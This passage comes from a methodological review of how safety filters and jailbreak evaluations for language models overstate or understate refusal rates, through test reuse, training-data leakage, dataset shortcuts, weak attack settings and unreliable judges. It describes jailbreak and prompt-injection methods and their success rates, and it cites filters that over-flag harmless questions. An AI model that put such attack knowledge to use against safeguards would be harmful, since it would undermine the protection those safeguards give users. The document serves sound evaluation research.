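The nearest safety case is a small project by Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. It searches for the best combination of system prompt and filter around a fixed model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Four safety instructions can each be on or off, which gives 16 system prompts. The filter is a classifier that can be off, or replace a response with a refusal when the risk score reaches 0.5 or 0.8. That makes 48 configurations. (The paper calls the 0.8 threshold "strict", although a higher threshold blocks less.)

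Abdulkadir scored all 48 on the same 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. He also used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings without trying them all. He ran it for 24 trials on ten prompts of each kind, then re-scored the best five configurations on the full sets of 50. The paper describes no held-out set, so the final figures come from the prompts used in the search.

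The paper's table allows a rough estimate of the inflation. It gives attack success rates on the malware prompts for 47 of the 48 configurations, ranging from 38% to 60% and averaging 47%. A rate of 47% on 50 prompts has a standard error of 7.1 points, and κ for 48 settings is 2.23. If the configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the best one would look 15.7 points safer than it is.

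That is too high, because every configuration faced the same prompts and some really were better. The scores had a standard deviation of only 4.8 points, so even if all the variation were luck, the formula would give 10.8 points. A little under half of the variance follows a consistent pattern. Attack success was lower on average with the filter at 0.5 than with no filter, and lower when the system prompt told the model not to go along with role-play. If that pattern is real, the expected inflation is about 6 points. A team that picked the configuration with the lowest malware figure, 38%, should expect about 44% on new requests of the same kind.

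One comparison in the paper probably reflects this luck. Abdulkadir illustrates the benefit of filtering with the model that had none of the four safety instructions. Adding the filter at 0.8 cut its malware attack success rate from 48% to 38%. Across the other 14 system prompts with both results, the same filter cut the rate by an average of 2.1 points. A filter at 0.5 should block everything that a filter at 0.8 blocks, yet with no safety instructions the attack success rate was 44% at 0.5. The model samples its answers at random, so the 38% result may partly reflect a run with unusually safe answers.

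These estimates apply to a team that picks by the malware figure alone. Optuna used a weighted score that also counted jailbreaks, harmless prompts and speed, so luck on any one measure mattered less. Re-scoring on 50 prompts also reduced the effect of luck. If the ten search prompts were among those 50, they counted for only a fifth of the new score, although picking the best of the five afterwards would add some inflation again.

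The judge is a bigger problem than the selection. The same classifier filters the responses and then judges whether the results are harmful, which Abdulkadir acknowledges as a source of bias. With the filter at 0.5, 14 of the 16 system prompts had a jailbreak attack success rate of exactly 90%, and the other two had 88%, even though the filter had already replaced every response that scored 0.5 or more with a fixed refusal. The classifier reads the prompt along with the response, so it was probably flagging the harmful prompt even when the response was a refusal. If so, the 90% doesn't measure how often the attacks worked, and testing on new prompts wouldn't fix that.

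*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) comes close to measuring inflation but does not isolate it. It tunes a protective suffix that the system adds after the user's input, and it draws on the harmful requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench for both tuning and evaluation. If any requests were used for both, the scores would include some inflation.

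*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) has a more careful design in one respect. Its defence is a small model that rewrites incoming prompts, and the researchers left the attack method under test out of that model's initial training. But the defence keeps learning throughout the evaluation, so its score applies to a system that adapts as attacks arrive. A developer who froze the defence before release couldn't assume the same result.

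### Choosing among private versions of a model

Companies can also benefit from the winner's curse by choosing among whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

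To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a gap due entirely to noise, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap may include a real difference in quality, but each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so it could also be noise.

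With a 95% margin of about 20 points, the standard error is about 10. If 27 equally good versions each had that much noise, then by the formula the highest score would be about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning 53% of votes against an opponent instead of 50%. That is a small difference in quality, but it is enough to pass several rivals.

Training on data from the test's source had a much larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning set from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark resembling the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Such training is closer to leakage than to selection, though the model may really have become better at the kind of question Arena users ask.

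### Why contests and image benchmarks show so little inflation

Two large studies of machine learning benchmarks found that reusing a test doesn't always inflate scores as much as it did in Hu and Tang's 16-item loops.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The model that scored best on the original ImageNet test got 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new one.

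Most of this drop came from a change of population, not from overfitting. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly recover the original ImageNet scores by including only the easiest images from their candidate pool. Overfitting should have made newer models drop furthest, because they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test. Instead, models with higher original scores generally dropped less, and the ranking hardly changed.

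Failures matter more than successes in a safety report, and the better models' error rates grew by a larger factor. On CIFAR-10, the top model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of one of the weakest less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Slightly harder images could produce this pattern without any overfitting. But a similar shift in a jailbreak test could triple the reported failure rate while lowering the refusal rate by only three points.

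*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 prediction contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test data while a contest runs, and the organisers rank the final entries on a private part. The two parts usually come from a random split, so neither should be systematically harder, and a large gap between scores would suggest overfitting. Contests scored by accuracy, with up to 35,000 entries, showed little sign of it. Even among the top 10% of entries, the gaps were typically under one percentage point.

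Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limits on test reuse make results more reliable at all. A position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), cites both studies as evidence that overfitting was not the main problem with reused benchmarks, relying mainly on the finding that models kept their ranking. A stable ranking is enough to choose between filters, but a safety report also gives an absolute refusal rate, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

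More recent work is also fairly reassuring about which configurations tuning selects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of tuning runs, the search never selected a configuration that did worse on test data than one it had already found. But a search can pick a good configuration and still overestimate its score, as GEPA did on TREC.

Test size explains much of the apparent conflict with Hu and Tang. Suppose a contest has 10,000 public items and 35,000 entries that are all truly 80% accurate. If the entries' errors were independent, the best score would be about 1.7 points too high. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75 between entries, it would be about 0.8 points too high, which is consistent with the Kaggle study.

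Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse. HarmBench's 410 test behaviours and JailbreakBench's 100 goals are far fewer. The Kaggle data also provide little evidence about tests that small. Five of the accuracy contests had unusually large gaps between public and private scores, and the researchers set them aside as outliers. They list small test sets as the likely cause in three contests, which had 90, 209 and 400 public items, and splits that weren't properly random as the likely cause in the other two. Because the gaps shrank among the very best entries, the researchers didn't attribute them to overfitting. Some contests with equally small public sets, including one with 50 items, were not outliers.

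Their main summary figure also averages the gap over every entry in a contest. For a team that publishes only its best result, the relevant gap is the winner's, which can be larger than the average.

Mania and colleagues suggested that one reason ImageNet has held up under repeated use is that the models tested on it are similar to each other. Similarity may also protect some jailbreak tests, especially those that compare filters differing only in their thresholds.

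Mania and colleagues also cite evidence that a test is harder to overfit through reuse when it has many possible labels. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, so randomly changing a wrong answer will rarely make it right. Each response in a refusal test either passes or fails, so any change to a failing result makes it a pass.

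## Why do filters do worse on prompts from a new source?

Picking the luckiest of 20 settings inflates a refusal rate by a few points on a 100-prompt test. Filters often lose far more on prompts from a new source, sometimes over half their score. Much of this loss comes from what filters learn in training, not from tuning on the test. If the harmful training examples differ from the harmless ones in format or wording, a filter can use those differences to sort them correctly without detecting harm.

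Suppose a team trains a filter on one-line criminal requests from one dataset and harmless office emails from another. The filter can separate the two just by learning that short commands are harmful. This rule also works on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, so a random split won't reveal the problem. The rule fails when somebody puts a harmful request in an email.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

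*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much filters depend on having been trained on a dataset. The study combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that a model will read. The filters were linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a risk score from a weighted sum of a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt).

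Fomin's main measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so tuning one can't inflate it.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and scores the remaining fifth. On the official test splits that six of the datasets provide, it reached 0.997. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets but one, scored the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the probe ranked 8.8% of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4% in cross-validation. Across four models, the AUC drop from cross-validation to leave-one-dataset-out testing ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B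 to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

For the six datasets with official test splits, Fomin also compared accuracy with and without training on the same source:

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same source | Accuracy with the source left out | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
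| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

Both figures in a row come from the same dataset, so harder prompts can't explain much of the difference. (The prompts aren't identical, because the first figure uses the official test split and the second uses a sample from the main collection.)

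When a dataset contains only harmful requests, the probe's accuracy is the share it flags, which is close to a refusal rate. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 91% of AdvBench requests but only 43% of HarmBench requests when the dataset being tested was left out of training. The two datasets are similar, and when Fomin left both out, the combined share flagged fell from 71% to 45%. Leaving out one dataset can therefore overstate how well a filter handles an unfamiliar source if a similar dataset stays in the training data.

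Thresholds don't transfer well either. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 on two of the datasets and 0.73 on another. A threshold tuned on one source may be far from the best one for the next, even if it was tuned on thousands of prompts with almost no selection noise.

The 0.912 AUC pools scores from separately trained probes, which can make the gap look larger. If some probes give higher scores across the board, the pooled AUC drops even when each one ranks its own prompts well. For the models other than Llama, Fomin chose which layer of activations to read by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, a mild case of double dipping that makes the gap look smaller.

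### What the filters learn instead of harm

Fomin tested whether a probe could recognise datasets by training a classifier to identify which of the 18 a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Knowing the dataset is often enough to tell whether a prompt is malicious, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. But the problem also affects datasets that contain a real mixture, with an average gap of 12.5 points across five of them.

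The classifier worked from the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Fomin used the same features to look for shortcuts. A feature's retention is the smallest value of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾/w over all the datasets, where w is its weight in the full probe and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A feature that detects harm should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is missing. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) had a retention below one half. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of 50 did. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give between 14% and 56% for Llama.

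Deleting all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven attempted remedies also failed, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training the probe against a classifier that predicted the dataset. Overall accuracy on left-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from the most direct remedy, which removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21 points but lowered it on a set of attacks through software tools by 34 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies the source therefore seems to identify harm too, so a developer can't simply delete it.

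Filters can also use vocabulary as a shortcut. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that safety datasets contain unusually many words with openly negative connotations, such as "steal", and more near-duplicates than a comparable set of school mathematics problems. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that a classifier that uses only which words occur, not their order, can recover the labels in many public safety datasets.

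Filters that rely on such words both miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that scored 94% to 99.7% on familiar data scored 23% to 38% on new data. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Such a filter can have a high refusal rate on a public test but a low one on disguised requests, while refusing many harmless requests in ordinary use.

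### Public prompts compared with newly written ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the filters may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the gap can't prove it.

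Part of the drop occurs because a smaller share of the new prompts are harmless. By the paper's totals, 500 of the public prompts (38%) were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones (7%). The score counts harmless prompts passed as well as harmful prompts blocked, so a filter that passes nearly everything will do better on the public set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97% of harmless prompts and blocked 22% of harmful ones overall. If it behaved identically on both sets, it would score about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, which accounts for 24 of the 26 points it lost.

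The published figures are detailed enough to estimate each filter's block rate on the harmful prompts alone. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Filter | Reported drop in accuracy | Public harmful prompts blocked | New harmful prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
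| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 points | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

For LlamaGuard-3-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the refusal rate may not have dropped at all. Young recommends Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as a possibly better choice where new attacks are likely, because its gap was the smallest. But a filter that flagged prompts at random would have no gap, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was right on only half of the harmful prompts and two-thirds of the harmless ones, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

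The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are much too large to be sampling error, which Young puts at about 8 points for the new set. But they don't prove contamination, because the new prompts were harder by design. Public prompts tend to ask openly for something harmful, such as malware, while the new ones present the request as academic research, a corporate security review or a customer's problem. Young notes that the new prompts may also be biased towards attacks that were expected to work. The filters were wrong 96.8% of the time on the 28 prompts with a business framing.

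Some of the labels are also debatable. In one prompt that a filter was supposed to block, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and its category seems to be counted as harmful in the paper's error figures. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, but a developer who built a filter to catch dangerous content would probably not want it to block either request.

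The paper's prompt counts are also inconsistent. The sources in its dataset table sum to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445, because the harmless ones sum to 610, not the 510 given in the table. A later breakdown lists 401 and 299 prompts from two jailbreak collections that the dataset table lists at 500 and 200. The paper describes a drop for all ten filters, but its results table has only nine. These discrepancies could not produce a 57-point drop, but they make the estimates above approximate.

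A filter can also score far lower because the new test measures a different task. That probably explains why ProtectAI v2, the rival filter that Neves and colleagues tested, scored zero on JailbreakBench's plain requests. In Fomin's tests, the same filter flagged every password-extraction attempt and 74% of jailbreaks, but none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

### Separating leakage from difficulty

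The cleanest way to separate the effect of unfamiliar prompts from that of harder prompts is to keep the test prompts fixed and change the filter's training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does this with the AEGIS 2.0 test set. A filter trained on other prompts from AEGIS 2.0 reached an F1 of 87.5%, and the same kind of filter trained on a different dataset, WildGuardMix, reached 82.1%. Difficulty can't explain the gap, but the two training sets may also differ in size and in what they count as unsafe.

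*Chasing Shadows* (2025) uses this design to measure leakage itself, on a task outside AI safety. The researchers trained models to find security flaws in code and added 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share leaked. Training on the exact test items and their answers can thus raise scores a lot, but this is weak evidence about a filter that has seen only similar prompts.

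*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to explaining why released filters do worse on prompts from a new source. Liu tested 15 detectors of prompt injection, setting each threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. It caught only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which hides them in the output of tools such as calendars and banking software.

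Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half but no attacks from its test half. The 95.1% covers only the test half. Adding the attacks from the training half raised it to 97.9%, so having seen the exact attacks made little difference. PIGuard probably benefited much more from training on the same kind of email and table.

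A further comparison supports this. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, but only as short, free-standing prompts. Liu placed all 62 in the product names of a simulated online shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the inputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't. With only nine unseen attacks, the difference is too small to be meaningful, but a large benefit from training on the attacks would probably have shown up. The best detector on AgentDojo, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of that benchmark's attacks, and Liu found no overlap between the benchmark and its training data. Its developers had trained it on text that looks like tool output. Liu's search could find only verbatim copies, so it may have missed paraphrased attacks.

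The ranking of the detectors also changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. Unlike the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested, prompt-injection detectors may not keep their order from one public benchmark to the next.

Young's comparison would need matched prompts to support a conclusion about contamination. The same people could write both sets from one list of harmful goals, with goals assigned to the two sets at random and the same share of harmless prompts in each. Then they would publish one set and keep the other private. For public prompts that already exist, a researcher can estimate difficulty with a reference filter that is too old to have seen them. If F is the score of the filter under suspicion and R is the reference filter's score, then

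leakage ≈ (F on public − F on new) − (R on public − R on new)

For example, if the suspected filter drops by 57 points and the reference drops by 40, the difference of about 17 points is attributed to leakage. This estimate is reasonable only if the two filters start with similar scores, because a filter that already misses nearly everything can't drop much further. Liu included a suitable reference, a general-purpose Llama model whose training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release.

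Matching can also show whether a filter responds to the harm in a prompt or to its wording and format. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that every prompt in one public set of attacks contained the same request with a different suffix, so a filter could score well by recognising that one request. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests and tested each with and without its suffix. Wu and Wei paired each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same wording. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one asks which makes passable stage money. For their jailbreak data, they put both requests inside the same jailbreak template, so a filter can't use the template to tell them apart.

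Even this leaves some clues. As Wu and Wei wrote the pairs, they counted words that appeared in only the harmful or only the harmless twin, and put those words in the opposite twin in later pairs. Among roughly half a million pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful twin still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless twin by 13,896. A round of editing cut the excess to 7,377.

### How much of each gap is double dipping

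Fomin's 8.4-point gap for Llama reflects a change in the population of prompts, and none of it appears to come from double dipping. The probe did as well on the official test splits as in cross-validation, so its AUC of 0.997 is a fair estimate for new prompts from the same six datasets, though a poor one for prompts from anywhere else.

Some researchers would still call it contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls contamination "distributional" when the test items are new but follow a pattern so common in training that a model can skip the intended reasoning. A filter that recognises a dataset's format fits that description. It isn't double dipping, though, because the test prompts weren't used to train the filter or choose its settings.

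In Liu's results, PIGuard's BIPIA score rose by about 3 points when the attacks it had trained on were added, while the gap between its BIPIA and AgentDojo scores was 93 points. The 3-point rise is leakage, which Liu kept out of the main result by using only the test half.

We can limit how much of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop came from selection, but not how much came from leakage. Picking the best of ten equally good filters on 1,300 prompts would inflate a 91% score by about 1.2 points, and the effect here is smaller because the ten clearly weren't equally good. Another 3 points come from the different share of harmless prompts. The remaining 53 or so could come from leakage, reliance on familiar wording, harder prompts or disputed labels. Young did not search the filters' training data, so we can't separate these causes using the published results.

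## Does tuning the attack raise or lower the reported refusal rate?

Tuning the attack can raise or lower the reported refusal rate. If a tester tries several attack settings on the test prompts and reports only the most successful one, the system looks less safe than it is, because part of that setting's success was luck with those prompts. The system looks safer than it is if the tester uses weak settings or the developer chooses the filter on the test prompts.

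| Choice | Effect on the reported refusal rate | Do fresh prompts correct it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the filter setting that refused the most | Too high | Yes |
| Keep the one attack setting that succeeded the most | Too low | Yes |
| Count a goal as a success if any of many tries worked | Lower, because it answers a different question | No |
| Use or report only weak attack settings | Too high | No |
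| Let a judge that over-flags score many tries per goal | Too low | No |

Weak attack settings can distort the reported refusal rate far more than luck does. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested bijection learning, an attack that sends requests in a made-up code, at 36 settings on 100 HarmBench prompts. Against Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of prompts, but 15 of the 36 settings never succeeded. A developer who had tested only one of those 15 could truthfully have reported an attack success rate of zero.

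An attack can make a system look safer than it does without one. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compared eight open models' answers to plain harmful requests with their answers to the same requests under eleven attacks. The attacks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

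### Why opposite biases don't cancel

Suppose the team with 20 filter settings, each with a true refusal rate of 90%, picks the best setting on 100 prompts under one attack. It will report about 95.6%, which is 5.6 points too high. An outside tester then runs two more attacks of equal strength on the same prompts and publishes the lowest of the three refusal rates. If the chance errors under different attacks are independent, the errors that raised the first score won't raise the new ones, and the filter will refuse about 90% of prompts under each new attack. The lower of those two scores will average 88.3%, so the published figure will be 1.7 points too low.

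If the errors are correlated, some of the filter's chance advantage will carry over and change the net error. The net error depends on how many settings each side tried and how much the results differed between settings. A reader can't work out either from the final percentage. A chance error that lowers the refusal rate by a few points also can't make up for an attack that was too weak to begin with.

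### One best setting, or the best setting for each prompt

A tester who has tried many attack settings can report the success rate of the single best one. Alternatively, the tester can count a prompt as a success if any setting worked on it, which amounts to using the best setting for each prompt. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal calculated both rates for bijection learning and for PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the request over several rounds.

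| Attack and target model | Settings | Average setting | Best single setting | Any setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best single setting's score is inflated by the winner's curse, because the same 100 prompts were used to choose the setting and to score it. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the effect is small. The best setting scored 81%, and only one other came close, at 80%. Picking the better of two equally good settings would inflate the score by about 2 points, so the chosen setting should succeed about 79% of the time on fresh prompts.

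Fresh prompts wouldn't lower the 100% in the last column in the same way, because a tester who ran all 36 settings on each new prompt would probably get close to 100% again. That is a fair estimate for an attacker who can try all 36 settings, but a poor one for an attacker who gets one try. These are different quantities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers label both "Top-1".

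The average across settings is harder to interpret, because an attacker has no reason to pick settings at random and anyone can lower the average by adding useless settings to the list. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal nonetheless conclude that the 81% overstates typical performance because it is about five times the average.

They also argue that the last column is so high because different settings succeed on different prompts. For PAIR, much of the increase could come from repetition alone, and running one template three times might have worked nearly as well. With one round of rewriting, PAIR's three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of the prompts for Mistral-7B. If the templates succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on 49% of prompts, and the measured figure was 48%.

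### 392 responses compared with one

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which the number of tries probably mattered more than the choice of attack. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies only the sampling settings. They reported that it succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix to add to the request.

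The two percentages measure different things. Generation Exploitation drew 8 responses from each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per prompt, and a scoring model passed the most harmful-looking one to the judge. GCG refined its suffix over 500 steps but drew only one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using the suffixes it produced during those steps.

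If each try on a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100 (p = 0.01), the probability that it answers at least once in 392 independent tries (k = 392) is 0.98.

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts and drew 49 responses at every setting. For the 13B model, the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries, however, rose steadily with temperature. (For the smaller 7B model, single tries also succeeded more often at higher temperatures.)

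The average success rate on a single try can stay flat even as the rates for individual prompts change. At low temperature, a model tends to give the same answer every time, so some prompts nearly always succeed and others never do. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate for many of the prompts that used to succeed, but raised it slightly above zero for many that never had. Over 49 tries, even a small chance per try is often enough to produce at least one success.

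This is also why putting the average single-try rate into the formula doesn't give the many-try rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chance of success varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The table applies this approach to four cases, each with a single-try success rate of 20%.

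| How the chance of success varies between prompts | At least one success in 49 tries |
| --- | --- |
| Every prompt has a 20% chance | Almost 100% |
| Moderate variation (beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4) | 92% |
| Most prompts near 0 or 1 (parameters 0.1 and 0.4) | 46% |
| A fifth of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 20% |

The single-try rate alone therefore gives almost no information about the risk from a persistent attacker. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures an attack's reliability with a third quantity, the share of prompts on which every try succeeds. This share falls as the number of tries grows. An attack that works 90% of the time on a prompt will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but has a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten.

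Repeating a plain request many times can succeed nearly as often as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, repeating each request 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% with about the same number of tries, but the earlier study used a different judge, so the comparison is rough. In that study, a single try with the plain requests had succeeded 31% of the time.

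In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a similar result at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 plain harmful requests once each, none of their three judges counted any successes. After 100 tries per request, a judge based on the model Qwen3 counted a success for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

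Changing the number of responses allowed per goal can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison on the model Vicuna, an attack that rewords the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 responses per goal, while an attack that sets the request inside a fictional story succeeded on 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewording attack fell to 16%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

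### Many tries also collect the judge's mistakes

The same formula applies to errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k tries is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would count about 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 tries, even if every response was harmless. After 392 tries it would count 98%, the same as a perfect judge would count for a system that fails on 1% of tries.

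In practice, a judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misclassifies one kind of response will keep doing so on the prompts that produce it, and may rarely be wrong on others. False successes would then affect fewer goals than the formula predicts, but they can still be common. In the test with 100 tries per request, Nguyen and colleagues' simplest judge counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It gave a success rate of 100%, though some of those responses were incoherent.

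One precaution is to use one judge to pick the most harmful-looking response and another to decide whether it counts as a successful attack, as Huang and colleagues did. In their replication, Chouldechova and colleagues found that this gave only a modestly lower success rate than using the same judge for both steps. Judge errors could still have been common, because the two judges were trained in the same way on different samples of the same data and may well have made the same mistakes.

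Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges tend to fail together. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five attacks, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four automatic judges. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. When three judges were all wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

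Those accuracy figures don't apply to jailbreak tests in general, because the people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded ordinary refusals, which are easy to judge. But the figures are relevant to attacks that rely on many tries, because those attacks also select responses that a judge has flagged. One of the five attacks makes small random changes to a request and can try up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, its reported success rate was the highest of any attack, but it fell to the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

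Their correction multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends the same correction, but his data show where it fails. He tested four judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. By majority vote, about 45% were harmful. The last column follows from his figures for precision and recall (the share of harmful responses that a judge catches).

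| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses flagged as harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Multiplying by precision lowers the HarmBench classifier's 53% to about 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers 8.4% to 7.9%, even further from the human figure, because that judge mainly errs by missing harmful responses. Gao acknowledges this limit. Dividing by recall as well would give the right total on these 596 responses, but the error rates may be quite different on another set.

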